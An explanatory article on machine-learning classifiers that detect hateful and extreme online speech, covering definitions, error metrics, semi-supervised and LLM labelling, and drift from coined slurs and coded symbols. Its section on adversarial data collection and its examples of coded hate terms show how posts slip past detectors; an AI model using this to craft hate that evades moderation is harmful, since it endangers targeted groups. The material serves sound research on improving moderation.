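# Detecting new forms of extreme online language with machine-learning classifiers, and the problem of drift

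## What extreme speech is and how a classifier judges it

Extreme speech is an umbrella term for hateful, dehumanising or extremist language. No large platform can have people read everything its users write, so platforms, newspapers and researchers use detectors, which are machine-learning classifiers that score each post and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A detector learns from posts that people judged in the past. The writers of extreme posts change their words and targets, and platforms change their rules, so a detector that worked well at its launch can start to miss new forms of abuse and flag harmless posts. Researchers call these changes drift. Judging whether a detector has got worse requires a fixed definition of what it should catch, and scholars of abusive language have never agreed on one.

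### Extreme speech and its neighbours

The term "extreme speech" comes from anthropology. Pohjonen and Udupa, in *Extreme Speech Online*, used cases from India and Ethiopia to argue that online vitriol does not divide neatly into hate speech and acceptable speech. Udupa (2023), in *Extreme speech*, gives the example of *gaali*, a Hindi word for abuse that is both joking and disrespectful. Gaali let newcomers enter debates that the state and the established press had dominated, but it also became a way to intimidate women who commented online. Udupa's concept therefore covers derogatory speech against any group, including the powerful, as well as exclusionary speech, which shuts out or harms people because of the group they belong to. Udupa calls it a framework for studying such talk in context, "not one more new definition", and says it is not a synonym for extremist speech. The looser umbrella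 use of the term covers the same broad range of speech without the fieldwork.

Hate speech is narrower because it targets people as members of a group. The United Nations' 2019 definition covers communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, based on their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. The legal scholar Susan Benesch points out in *Challenges and Perspectives of Hate Speech Research*, edited by Strippel, Paasch-Colberg and colleagues (2023), that "I hate you" is generally not hate speech, even when the speaker means it.

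Philosophers have found even this narrower idea hard to define. Barnes (2022), in the encyclopedia entry *Hate Speech*, reports four bases for a definition from the legal scholar Robert Post: the harm that speech causes, the ideas it conveys, the kinds of words it uses, and its bearing on people's dignity. Post thinks that none of them captures an essence, and that whoever picks one must justify it by its results. Barnes tries out a harm-based definition by Susan Brison, which covers face-to-face vilification, speech that creates a hostile or intimidating environment, and group libel. "Arabs out of France" plausibly creates such an environment. "Only French Nationals should occupy France" says roughly the same thing more mildly. Many readers will find it odious and many others will not, but a detector has to label it as either hate speech or not.

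Toxicity includes rudeness as well as hatred. In 2018 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, ran a competition on 150,000 hand-labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and defined a toxic comment as one likely to make a reader leave the discussion. The computer scientist Julian Risch, writing in Strippel and colleagues' volume, considers this definition's breadth its main advantage, since it puts profanity, insults, threats and hate under one label. But what drives readers away varies between communities. Taken literally, the definition would not count a politely racist comment as toxic on a forum where everybody agrees with it.

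Benesch coined the term "dangerous speech" for any expression that can raise the risk that its audience will condone or join in violence against another group. Speech that stirs up fear can do this without being hateful. The Dangerous Speech Project, which Benesch founded, holds that identifying dangerous speech requires looking at the speaker, the audience, the medium and the historical setting as well as the content. During monitoring around Kenya's 2013 elections, a coder marked the sentence "I hate Raila" as dangerous. Benesch objected that it attacked a single politician, Raila Odinga. The coder answered that in Kenya at that time, hating Raila meant hating the Luo, the ethnic group in which Odinga was a leader.

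Terrorist content is even harder to recognise from its wording. Benesch notes that people call content extremist for different reasons: because extremists made it, because it shows and endorses gore, or because it recruits. Recruiting material may describe a safe and satisfying life inside the group without using any hateful words.

### Why the definition decides what counts as an error

A detector can be judged only against a set of correct labels, and those labels depend on someone's definition. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) identifies 14 building blocks in 20 definitions. Four of them make up its basic definition: a form of communication, a target, problematic content, and a link between the attack and a characteristic that the target's group shares. Without the link, the definition describes offensive language. Melis and colleagues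 then gave three language models the same posts with differently worded definitions. More detailed definitions sometimes reduced the number of missed hateful posts and sometimes reduced false alarms, and the effect varied between models.

*Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) turned the ideas of Udupa, a co-author, into labels for a detector. Fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collected 20,297 extreme passages and sorted them into derogatory speech, which calls for moderation but generally not removal, and exclusionary or dangerous speech, which in most cases calls for removal. An insult to a government minister is classed as derogatory, to leave room for political argument. Removing it would therefore be an error under these labels, though correct under a toxicity standard.

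When a second fact-checker labelled the same passages, the two agreed 63% of the time overall but only 19% of the time on dangerous speech. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.23. The task was harder than most because the collection had no neutral posts, which would have been easy to agree on. The definition of dangerous speech also required an influential speaker and an audience with grievances, but the second fact-checker saw only the text. A detector that reads only text also lacks this information about the speaker and audience. Udupa recalls that one fact-checker said every extreme passage was dangerous in the broad sense. Udupa found this legitimate, but asked for tighter categories because a model trained on them could have regulatory consequences.

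### Four hard cases

When a gay man greets a friend with a slur that strangers have shouted at them both, the greeting is extreme under a definition based on words but not under one based on harm or dignity. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran 300 posts containing one of three slurs through eight systems built on language models and through Perspective, Jigsaw's older toxicity detector. At least five members of the affected community had judged each post, and agreement with their majority verdict was poor, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, though it was designed mainly for screening conversations with chatbots. LlamaGuard 3's high rate of flagging reclaimed slurs is harder to excuse, because its written policy prohibits text that demeans or dehumanises people, and a faithful reading of that policy would allow them. Better definitions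 would not fully solve the problem, because the human judges assumed that the author belonged to the group, and a post seldom shows whether that is true.

Someone who quotes a slur to condemn it is mentioning the word, which philosophers distinguish from using it. Only a definition based on words counts the mention as extreme speech. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on expert-written rebuttals that repeated phrases from the hateful statements they answered. Perspective's score for attacks on identity flagged 21% of the rebuttals. GPT-4 flagged 9%, and also missed 20% of the real hate. The margins of error ran from about five to ten points and these models are now old, but mistakes of this kind affect people who are arguing against hate.

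Ironic posts are harder to judge, for people as well as classifiers. Under a news report of a burglary, someone writes: "So glad our new neighbours are enriching the culture." No word in it is offensive. Judged by the idea it conveys, it is a sneer at immigrants, unless the writer is parodying people who sneer at them. Only some of the definitions that Melis and colleagues collected mention implicit hate. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025, of which only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of five commercial services. One of them, Perspective, missed 21% of the hateful comments in a collection of long, explicit ones, 55% in a human-written collection heavy with implied stereotypes, and 75% in a partly machine-written one. Not all implicit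 hate is ironic, so these figures only approximate how often Perspective misses ironic hate.

The last case is an ordinary word with an insider meaning. Benesch gives two examples. In South Sudan, "MTN", the name of a mobile phone company, became a slur against Dinka people. Insiders took the company's slogan, "Everywhere you go", as a reference to the claim that the Dinka had invaded other groups' lands. In France, people have used a pineapple to mock Jews. The choice between definitions based on harm, ideas or dignity matters little here, since a slur against the Dinka is hate speech under any of them. The difficulty is that a detector has no information about the insider meaning, and flagging every "MTN" would also flag customers' complaints about their phone bills.

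### From text to flag

A website sends the text of a post to the detector and gets back one or more scores, often one per category, such as insult or threat. A high score means that the text resembles posts that people labelled as belonging to that category; it does not measure how much damage the post will do. The website, not the supplier, usually picks the threshold and decides what happens to a post that scores above it. It can delete the post, hold it, put it behind an age barrier, attach a warning, stop recommending it, or send it to a human moderator with the score as a guide. Some sites send moderators only the posts close to the threshold and automate decisions on the rest. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw advises against full automation, but a blog with no staff may have few alternatives.

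Perspective's users have included the *New York Times* and Vox Media, and in 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to check their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to a Jigsaw manager interviewed in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). OpenAI also has its own detector to filter what goes through ChatGPT. Perspective became the de facto standard measure of toxicity for researchers, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, and platforms are moving to language models that judge posts against a written policy.

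### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector screens 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are extreme. It flags 800 of the extreme posts, so its recall, the share of extreme posts that it flags, is 80%. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 acceptable posts, a false positive rate of 1%. Of the 1,790 flagged posts, 800 are extreme, so its precision, the share of flagged posts that are extreme, is about 45%. More than half of the flagged posts a moderator reviews would be acceptable despite the low false positive rate, because acceptable posts are so much more common that 1% of them outnumber 80% of the extreme ones.

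Plain accuracy hides all this. The detector is right about 98.8% of the posts. A fake detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99%. Anke Stoll, in Strippel and colleagues' volume, calls this the accuracy trap and gives mock instructions for building a worthless classifier that shines by it. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

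In this example, F1 for the extreme class is about 0.57. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if either precision or recall is low, and a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes. The acceptable class scores 0.99, so macro F1 is 0.78, which makes the detector look much better than its extreme-class score does.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row of the table shows the example. The figures in the other two rows are invented, but any detector's recall and false positive rate rise or fall together when its threshold moves.

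| Threshold | Extreme posts flagged (recall) | Acceptable posts flagged (false positive rate) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 600 (60%) | 198 (0.2%) | 75% | 0.67 |
| Starting point | 800 (80%) | 990 (1%) | 45% | 0.57 |
| Lower | 900 (90%) | 4,950 (5%) | 15% | 0.26 |

The higher threshold has the best F1, but it lets through 200 more extreme posts than the starting point. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged posts. A site that deletes them automatically has reason to prefer the top row, while one that looks for threats of violence and has moderators to spare might accept the bottom row.

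A badly placed threshold can also make a detector look worse than it is. On the partly machine-written collection in Hartmann and colleagues' audit, Perspective classified only 62% of posts correctly, but a randomly chosen hateful post had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The scores separated hateful from acceptable posts better than the threshold did. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of acceptable posts, so there was room to lower the threshold and catch more hateful ones.

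Half of the material in the audit's collections was hateful, which is sensible for comparing services but misleading as a guide to what a moderator would see day to day. If 50,000 of the 100,000 posts were extreme, the same recall of 80% and false positive rate of 1% would give a precision of almost 99%.

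## How detectors are trained from labelled and unlabelled text

Hateful posts are so rare that a collection in which half the posts are hateful, like those in the audit, has to be assembled deliberately. In *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech*, Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang (2017) labelled 5,000 random tweets from the 2016 American election season and found 31 hateful ones, or 0.6%. At that rate, finding 5,000 hateful examples would mean labelling about 800,000 tweets. Supervised training, the standard way to build a detector, needs thousands of labelled examples of both extreme and acceptable posts. Semi-supervised training needs fewer labels because it also uses unlabelled posts. Each method involves its own shortcuts, and many of a detector's later mistakes come from them.

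### Collecting the posts

The most common shortcut for finding examples to label is to search for offensive words. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Thomas Davidson and colleagues used Hatebase, an online list of slurs, to collect tweets. Most of the tweets were rude but not hateful. A majority of labellers judged only about 5% to be hate speech, and they were unanimous on 1.3%.

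Collecting posts by community avoids the need for a word list, since a forum devoted to hating some group supplies plenty of examples. The drawback, which *A Web of Hate* (2017) illustrates with Reddit, is that hateful communities and support groups for the people they target discuss the same topics and share much of their vocabulary. Posts can also be collected by searching for neutral topics. For *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023), Kulkarni, Masud and colleagues gathered 51,367 tweets on subjects such as Brexit and India's withdrawal of banknotes. The hateful and neutral tweets in their collection use similar words. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two vocabularies, which is lower the more alike they are, was 0.118, against 0.347 in Davidson's collection. Such posts are harder for a detector to tell apart, but they look more like what a moderator sees.

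Purely random sampling is rare because it is expensive. *HateDay* (2024) is an exception, which labelled a random sample of 240,000 tweets from all those posted on 21 September 2022 to test detectors under realistic conditions. Training sets more often combine a random sample with posts likely to be abusive.

Searching for abusive posts can also give a collection patterns that have nothing to do with abuse. A widely used collection that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016 contains many sexist remarks about women as football commentators, and a single account wrote 99% of its racist tweets. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained a classifier on this collection and tested it on 500 random tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words such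 as "announcer" from the collection, the classifier's F1 on it fell from 80.5 to 74.7, so part of its score had come from recognising the topic.

*How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) reports that classifiers trained on hate speech against one group do poorly at detecting hate speech against other groups, especially when one group is defined by, say, religion and the other by gender.

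### Labelling them

Several people usually label each post, and the majority decides. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that settle disagreements this way. Agreement depends on who the annotators are and what they have to decide. Two researchers and a lexicographer on Kulkarni and colleagues' project revised their guidelines until their agreement reached 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average agreement fell to 0.71 when ten professional annotators took over. Most disagreements concerned a category for posts that provoke without being offensive.

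Majority voting gives a post the same label whether its annotators split two to one or agreed unanimously. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares this with two alternatives on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts with three annotators each. One is the soft label, which records a two-to-one split as 0.67 and 0.33. The other gives the model a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. Neither method eliminates disagreement. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, such methods changed which comments the models and annotators agreed on more than how closely they agreed overall.

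Majority voting works especially badly for coded language. If only one labeller in three recognises an insider insult, the post is labelled acceptable, and the detector learns to classify it that way.

### From words to a score

The simplest detectors count words. Because "the" is frequent everywhere and tells a detector little, many of them weight the counts by TF-IDF, which *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) writes as:

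TF-IDF(t, d) = (count of t in d / number of words in d) × log(N / (1 + DF(t)))

Here t is a word, d a post, N the number of posts, and DF(t) the number of posts that contain t. A word scores high if it is frequent in the post and rare elsewhere. Some words strongly suggest that a post is hateful. In a collection of tweets about jihadism, *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) found "kuffar" (unbeliever) in about 1,500 hateful tweets and 25 safe ones.

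Logistic regression, a common word-count model, gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a post and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It can distinguish "take out the trash" from "take out *that* trash", said of a neighbour, only by the different weights of "the" and "that". Transformers such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. BERT learns to do this in pretraining by filling in hidden words in a huge body of text. To fine-tune it, a developer adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled posts.

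Both kinds of model typically learn by minimising cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

N is now the number of training posts, yᵢ is 1 if people labelled post i extreme and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the model's score for it. An extreme post with a score of 0.9 adds a loss of 0.11 before averaging, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the average loss, L. With soft labels, yᵢ can be a fraction. Developers who have few extreme examples often multiply the loss on those examples by a constant so that the more numerous acceptable posts do not dominate training.

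In logistic regression, each training post changes only the weights of the words it contains, so a word that never occurs in the training posts keeps its starting weight, normally zero, and adds nothing to the score. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into pieces and uses the words around it, so the word does affect the score, but BERT did not learn that effect from the labels.

The last step is to set the threshold. The developer scores a separate set of labelled posts, the validation set, computes precision and recall at many thresholds, and picks one that suits the site. A threshold chosen on a collection with a high share of abuse can fail badly on ordinary traffic. Gao and colleagues trained a baseline logistic regression model on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, 35% of which are abusive, and had it flag only posts scoring above 0.9. When they applied it to 62 million tweets from around the election,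 fewer than 9% of the tweets it flagged were hateful.

### Word counts and transformers compared

Early word-count models scored well in tests. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) describes a logistic regression model that had an overall F1 of 0.90 but still confused hate speech with merely offensive language. Most researchers have since switched to transformers or large language models, which were used in 55.4% of the studies in the review that Vergani summarises.

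*SOLID* (Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) compared several kinds of model on OLID, a set of 14,100 hand-labelled tweets. BERT scored a macro F1 of 0.816 at telling offensive tweets from inoffensive ones. A model based on the frequencies of single words and word pairs scored 0.684, slightly higher than an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads words in order.

The advantage disappeared on harder tweets. Rosenthal and colleagues built a larger test set and divided it into easy and hard tweets according to how confident their models had been. On the easy tweets, BERT scored 0.983, and a rule that flagged any tweet containing one of 22 curse words scored 0.936. On the hard tweets, the curse-word rule scored 0.580 and BERT scored at best 0.570. The split put BERT at some disadvantage, because its low confidence helped determine which tweets counted as hard. Even so, they concluded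 that BERT was probably relying too much on curse words.

The training data often matter more than the type of model. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compared 38 models. One neural network had an F1 of 97% on one dataset and 65% on another, while similar networks differed by only a few points on the same dataset.

### How keywords come to dominate

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, traced the problem from data collection to the detector's errors. They searched three datasets, Davidson, Founta and AbuseEval, for 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. Davidson was built with Hatebase. Founta combines a random sample with tweets selected for slurs, swear words and negative sentiment. AbuseEval reuses OLID's tweets, which came from searches for milder phrases such as "you are" and "gun control".

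| Dataset | Posts with a slur or swear word | Abusive posts without one |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 24,563 of 24,783 (99%) | 22 of 1,430 (2%) |
| Founta | 31,945 of 99,996 (32%) | 2,292 of 4,965 (46%) |
| AbuseEval | 2,054 of 14,100 (15%) | 2,163 of 2,927 (74%) |

A detector trained on Davidson's data can learn from only a couple of dozen examples of abuse without a listed word. When Yin and Zubiaga fine-tuned BERT separately on each of the three datasets, it strongly tended to classify posts without keywords as harmless every time.

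The opposite error, flagging an innocent post because it contains a swear word, depended more on the labelling. Davidson's labellers had a paragraph explaining each category and an instruction not to judge by words alone, and the resulting model seldom made this error. Founta's labellers started with very brief definitions and relied heavily on keywords, and the model trained on their labels made the error most often. BERT's macro F1 was between 0.63 and 0.75 on new posts from its training dataset, and between 0.47 and 0.63 on the other two datasets. These detectors are weakest on extreme speech that contains none of the old keywords, and new forms usually contain none.

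### Self-training and its confident mistakes

Unlabelled posts are free and plentiful, and they contain the words people use now. Self-training puts them to use by letting the model label them. A developer trains a model on the labelled posts, scores the unlabelled ones, keeps those on which the model is confident, treats its verdicts as correct labels, and trains again, often for several rounds. These machine-made labels are pseudo-labels. The combined loss is:

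L = L(labelled) + λ · (1/M) Σⱼ 1[cⱼ ≥ τ] · H(ŷⱼ, pⱼ)

The first term is the cross-entropy on human labels. In the second, M is the number of unlabelled posts, pⱼ is the score, ŷⱼ is the pseudo-label (1 if the earlier score that produced it was at least 0.5, otherwise 0), and H is the cross-entropy between ŷⱼ and pⱼ. The confidence cⱼ is the larger of that earlier score and one minus it. The bracket equals 1 if the confidence reaches the cut-off τ and 0 otherwise, which excludes uncertain posts. λ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. Some versions alternate between labelling and training, and some use pseudo-labels alone in the later rounds.

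Raising the cut-off τ admits fewer wrong pseudo-labels but discards more data. If τ is too low, the model trains on many of its own errors, a problem known as confirmation bias. *FixMatch* (2020) measured this trade-off on images.

Self-training works well when a new word keeps company with old ones. If a new insult mostly appears next to slurs that the model already recognises, the model labels those posts extreme and picks up the new word along the way. It goes wrong when the new usage looks harmless. Take "MTN", the phone company whose name became a slur against Dinka people, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 unlabelled posts contain it:

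- 900 come from customers, and the model scores them 0.03.
- 60 are insults that read like talk about phones, and the model scores them 0.03 as well.
- 15 are insults that also contain a familiar slur, and the model scores them 0.90.
- 25 are insults with scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

With a cut-off of 0.85, the model keeps 975 posts and labels 960 acceptable and 15 extreme. Only 60 of these pseudo-labels are wrong, an error rate of 6%. But 10% of the original posts with "MTN" were insults, while only 1.5% of those in the new training data are labelled extreme, so the model learns that "MTN" is a sign of an acceptable post. In the next round, the scores of the 25 doubtful insults tend to fall, and some may enter the training data as acceptable too.

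Raising the cut-off to 0.95 makes the problem worse, because it removes the 15 correctly labelled insults and keeps all 60 mistakes. If a person labelled one of those 60 posts correctly, the loss on it would be 3.5, compared with 0.03 for the pseudo-label. That larger loss would move the model strongly towards the new meaning, but hundreds of pseudo-labels each move it slightly away.

Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tested how well self-training adapts a detector to unfamiliar material. They trained BERT on one of three English datasets (Davidson's, HateXplain and HatEval, which covers hate against women and immigrants) and adapted it to another, in all six combinations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random hateful post scores higher than a random acceptable one; guessing gives 0.5. BERT averaged 0.672 without adaptation and 0.647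 after up to six rounds of self-training with a confidence cut-off of 0.85. AUC fell in three of the six cases and rose in one. In the other two, self-training could not start because BERT was not confident enough about any post.

Self-training has worked better when the unlabelled text resembled the labelled text. In *Who Shapes Brazil's Vaccine Debate?* (2026), it improved a classifier of YouTube comments on vaccines, particularly for the rarer opinions, after a filter removed uncertain pseudo-labels.

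### Labels from several models or from a word list

Using several different models can reduce the effect of errors that only one of them makes. In co-training, models that rely on different clues label posts for one another. Rosenthal and colleagues used a variant called democratic co-training to build SOLID, a set of nine million tweets. They collected tweets by searching for very common words such as "the" and "of", so that the subject matter would be close to random. They trained four models on OLID: BERT, the LSTM, the word-frequency model, and FastText, a small, fast model that also uses parts of words. SOLID includes the average and spread of the four models' confidence scores for each tweet, so users can discard tweets for which the scores varied widely.

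Adding SOLID helped most when the model was weak or had few training examples. For telling offensive tweets from inoffensive ones, OLID had over 13,000 training examples, and adding SOLID slightly lowered BERT's macro F1, from 0.816 to 0.809, but raised that of the weaker FastText from 0.662 to 0.720. For identifying whether the target was a person, a group or something else, OLID had only about 4,000 examples, and BERT rose from 0.589 to 0.643. On the first task, Rosenthal and colleagues gave BERT only 20,000 of the nine million tweets to save computing power, and they found that using more did not help. Four models trained on the same 13,000 tweets make many of the same errors, and averaging their predictions does not remove an error that all of them make.

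Gao and colleagues used no human labels for training. They picked 20 slurs that seemed unambiguous and labelled every tweet containing one of them hateful. Labels from a rule like this are called weak labels because the rule is often wrong. They then used a method called two-path bootstrapping, in which two learners searched 10 million unlabelled tweets from October 2016. The first added a word to the slur list if it was at least 100 times as frequent in the hateful tweets as in the whole collection. The second, an LSTM trained with ten random tweets for every hateful one, added tweets that it scored at 0.9 or more. The finds from both went into a common pool, which each learner trained on in the next round. Gao and colleagues stopped after four rounds, based on the LSTM's precision on an older labelled set.

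They tested the two-learner system on the 62 million later tweets and compared it with models trained on Waseem and Hovy's human labels and with versions that used only one of the learners.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, human labels | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| LSTM, human labels | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Slur learner alone | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| LSTM alone, weak labels | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
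| Both learners together | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The two learners did much better together than apart, because each supplied tweets that the other would have missed. About a third of the tweets that the LSTM flagged contained no word from the slur list. The recall figures are rough, as they rest on the 31 hateful tweets in the random sample, and the models trained on human labels were at a disadvantage because their training set was unusual. The system also strayed from its target, as only 86 of the 261 words it found that were missing from existing slur databases were strong slurs. The other 175 came from discussions of identity and politics, such as "Zionism". Some of the original slurs have innocent meanings, or communities have reclaimed them, so the first labels already contained mistakes, which led to more as the system learned from them.

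### Further pretraining on forum text

Developers can also use unlabelled posts without having a machine label them first. They continue BERT's fill-in-the-blank training on forum text, then fine-tune the model on labelled posts as usual. HateBERT, for example, was made by continuing BERT's training on 1.5 million English Reddit posts.

In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) did the same with web discussions in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese that were not selected for hate, and tested the models on sixteen datasets. When the training and test languages matched, macro F1 was higher than with ordinary BERT by 3.1 points in German, 0.5 in Spanish and 0.3 in English. A multilingual version gained 1.5 points on average when fine-tuned on seven datasets and 0.6 when fine-tuned on all sixteen.

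These gains are modest, and they shrink as labelled data become plentiful. But further pretraining avoids the problem in the "MTN" example. A model can learn from it that the word now appears in two kinds of conversation, without being trained to treat either kind as acceptable. Labelled posts are still needed to show which kind is extreme.

### Labels from large language models

Researchers now often use a large language model to label training data. In *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of posts on Japanese X meant to provoke anger, the model labelled the training posts and people checked a sample. Smaller classifiers learned from these labels and then classified most of the posts. They need much less computing power than the large model to run on millions of posts.

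When a language model labels the text, its instructions serve as the labelling guidelines. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used Claude models to rate how likely a comment was to make the reader leave a discussion, which is essentially Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of model and prompt changes the labels substantially, and that some models favour whichever answer the prompt lists first.

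Shubeli and colleagues tested such labels in the same six transfers in which self-training had failed. They asked the eight-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 the question in ten different wordings and averaged its answers. LLaMA-3 alone reached an AUC of 0.874. BERT, fine-tuned on the answers with at least 85% confidence, reached 0.861, up from 0.672. Adding 200 randomly chosen human labels gave 0.865, compared with 0.765 for BERT with the human labels alone. With 2,000 human labels, the machine labels made little difference (0.899 with them, 0.891 without). The best combination for each pair of datasets averaged 0.914, but this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the combinations after seeing the test results.

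Measured against the datasets' own labels, 7.3% of the confident machine labels were wrong in Davidson's data, 24.2% in HatEval and 35.2% in HateXplain. Nearly all the errors in HateXplain were false alarms. Some of these may reflect differences of definition, because the researchers counted posts as not hateful when HateXplain's labellers had reached no majority. A weaker language model, OLMo-1B, got 41% of its confident labels wrong, and its labels added nothing when 2,000 human labels were available. On HatEval's official test set, which differs somewhat from its training data, the one combination the researchers tried scored only 0.657 and 0.683, well below LLaMA-3's own 0.763. All three datasets are older than LLaMA-3 and may have been in its training data, so the experiment does not test how well the method handles new terms. If a language model does not recognise that "MTN" can be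 a slur, its confident errors enter the training data, as they do in self-training.

Adding more machine-labelled text can also raise a classifier's average score without improving detection on every test set. Dang and colleagues added about 46,000 texts labelled by the language model Qwen2.5-14B to their seven human-labelled datasets. BERT's macro F1 over all sixteen test sets rose from 71.6 to 75.2. Its English score rose by 8.5 points, but its German score fell by 3.5. Nearly all of the English improvement came from Davidson's tweets, where the score rose from 49.4 to 78.4. Changes on the other six English sets ranged from −3.7 to +1.5 points.

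### Writing posts to fool the detector

In adversarial data collection, people write posts that the current detector gets wrong, developers add these posts to the training data, and the process is repeated with the new model. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a web platform for doing this with many language tasks, and argues that fixed test sets had made models look more capable than they were.

In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues applied the method to hate speech. They wanted to avoid relying on keywords to collect data, and to correct models that treated every slur or mention of gay people as hateful or that missed sarcasm, misspellings or hate against unfamiliar targets. They trained their first model on 11 existing datasets with 468,928 entries. Twenty trained annotators then wrote posts over four rounds, seeing the model's classifications as they worked, and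 colleagues checked the labels.

From the second round on, half of the new entries were small edits of other entries that reversed the correct label. An annotator might replace "black people" with "the local council" in an insult, or turn an attack into "It's wonderful having gay people round here". Since nearly all the words stay the same, a model cannot get both versions right by spotting a keyword.

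Over the four rounds, the share of entries that fooled the model fell from 54.7% to 27.7%, even though the annotators were getting better at fooling it. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases, rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. Perspective had scored 77%. HateCheck is not entirely independent evidence, because the annotators' list of tricks in the second round covered many of the same weaknesses. Passing it also shows only that a model lacks certain known faults.

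The method is expensive, requiring four months of paid work and expert supervision for about 41,000 entries, and it can introduce its own patterns into the data. Some annotators filled in templates of the form "[group] are [bad quality]", which the model quickly learned, so the team banned them. Scores also dropped when the test posts came from annotators whose writing was absent from the training data, much as Wiegand and colleagues would have predicted. In the last round, the model still misclassified 44.5% of entries containing implied hate, compared with 18.3% of threats. The annotators could also write only the kinds of hate they knew or could find in 2020, so they could not include terms coined later.

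## What makes a form of extreme language new

The clearest example of a new form of extreme language is a word coined after a detector was trained. Other new forms are partly old. People give an existing word a new meaning, use a harmless word as code for a slur, change a spelling or symbol, direct familiar abuse at a new target, or apply an old accusation to a new event. In each case, the detector's training posts contained no example with the same wording, meaning and target. A form can therefore be new relative to the training data even if it is already familiar to users of the forum where it started.

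### Coined words and altered symbols

"Goyslop" joins *goy*, Hebrew and Yiddish for a non-Jew, to "slop". *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, traces the word to a conspiracy theory on the forum 4chan that Jewish elites spread unhealthy processed food to weaken everyone else. A word-count model trained before the word existed can score only the rest of the post, which may just be about food. BERT splits the word into smaller pieces, but these may not be "goy" and "slop".

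A harmless but unfamiliar word can change how a detector classifies a sentence. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 341 pairs of sentences from Reddit. The second sentence in each pair replaced one word with a recent term, such as "doomscrolling", and kept the meaning, so the classification should have stayed the same. Six models changed it in more than 10% of the pairs, GPT-4o in 9.4%, and Perspective, which had the best macro F1, in 2.9%. The terms came from general vocabulary and the models are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether current models recognise new slurs.

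New symbols can cause a more basic failure, because the punctuation that forms them may be removed before a classifier processes the text. Tuters and Hagen, in *US AND (((THEM)))*, trace the triple parentheses to an antisemitic podcast of 2014, which played an echo effect whenever someone mentioned a Jewish-sounding surname. By 2016, trolls on Twitter were typing three brackets on each side of a name to mark the person as Jewish. A classifier trained before this use began would treat the brackets as ordinary punctuation, even if they were kept in the text. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, found the triple parentheses among the ten terms most closely associated with hateful tweets in their collection, but they then removed punctuation from the tweets before training their classifier.

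### New meanings for old words

"Gammon" is a British word for ham that became a political insult. Di Bonaventura and colleagues use it to show how several changes can happen together. The word gained a new sense, moved into a new topic and took on a hostile tone. In the older posts used to train a detector, it appears mostly in talk about food. The researchers argue that models rely on such older associations because their training data contain more evidence for them than for newer ones.

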